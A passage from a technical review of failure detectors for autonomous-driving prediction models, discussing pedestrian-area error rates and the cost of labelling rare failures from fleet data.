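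The three papers in the table don't give separate detection scores for pedestrians or cyclists in their main results. Guo and Su do analyze prediction errors in pedestrian-heavy areas, where the probability of switching between low and high errors was 0.91 per step, compared with 0.15 for cars following one another on a highway. A threshold chosen on highway data may therefore work poorly around pedestrians.

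In the main tests, alarms also do not change how the car drives, although Farid and colleagues did use their detector, as a proof of concept, to decide when the car should make a new plan. None of the three papers reports results from a detector running on a commercial fleet.

A fleet could supply enough driving to measure rare failures, but labelling the cases is harder. If one case in 10,000 is a failure, finding 90 failures would take about 900,000 cases, or 250 hours of driving at one case per second. A person spending ten seconds on each case would need 2,500 hours to label them all. Checking only the cases that raised an alarm would be quicker, but it would not reveal the failures the detector missed. If the detector missed 7.9% of the 90 failures, about seven would be among the 824,000 cases without an alarm, and a random sample of several thousand of those cases would probably contain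 none.

Once the outcomes are known, software could narrow the search, for example by ranking every case by regret. If people checked only the top 1%, labelling those 9,000 cases would take about 25 hours. This would work only if real failures reliably ranked in the top 1%, which researchers could test on a smaller set of recordings in which people had labelled every case.
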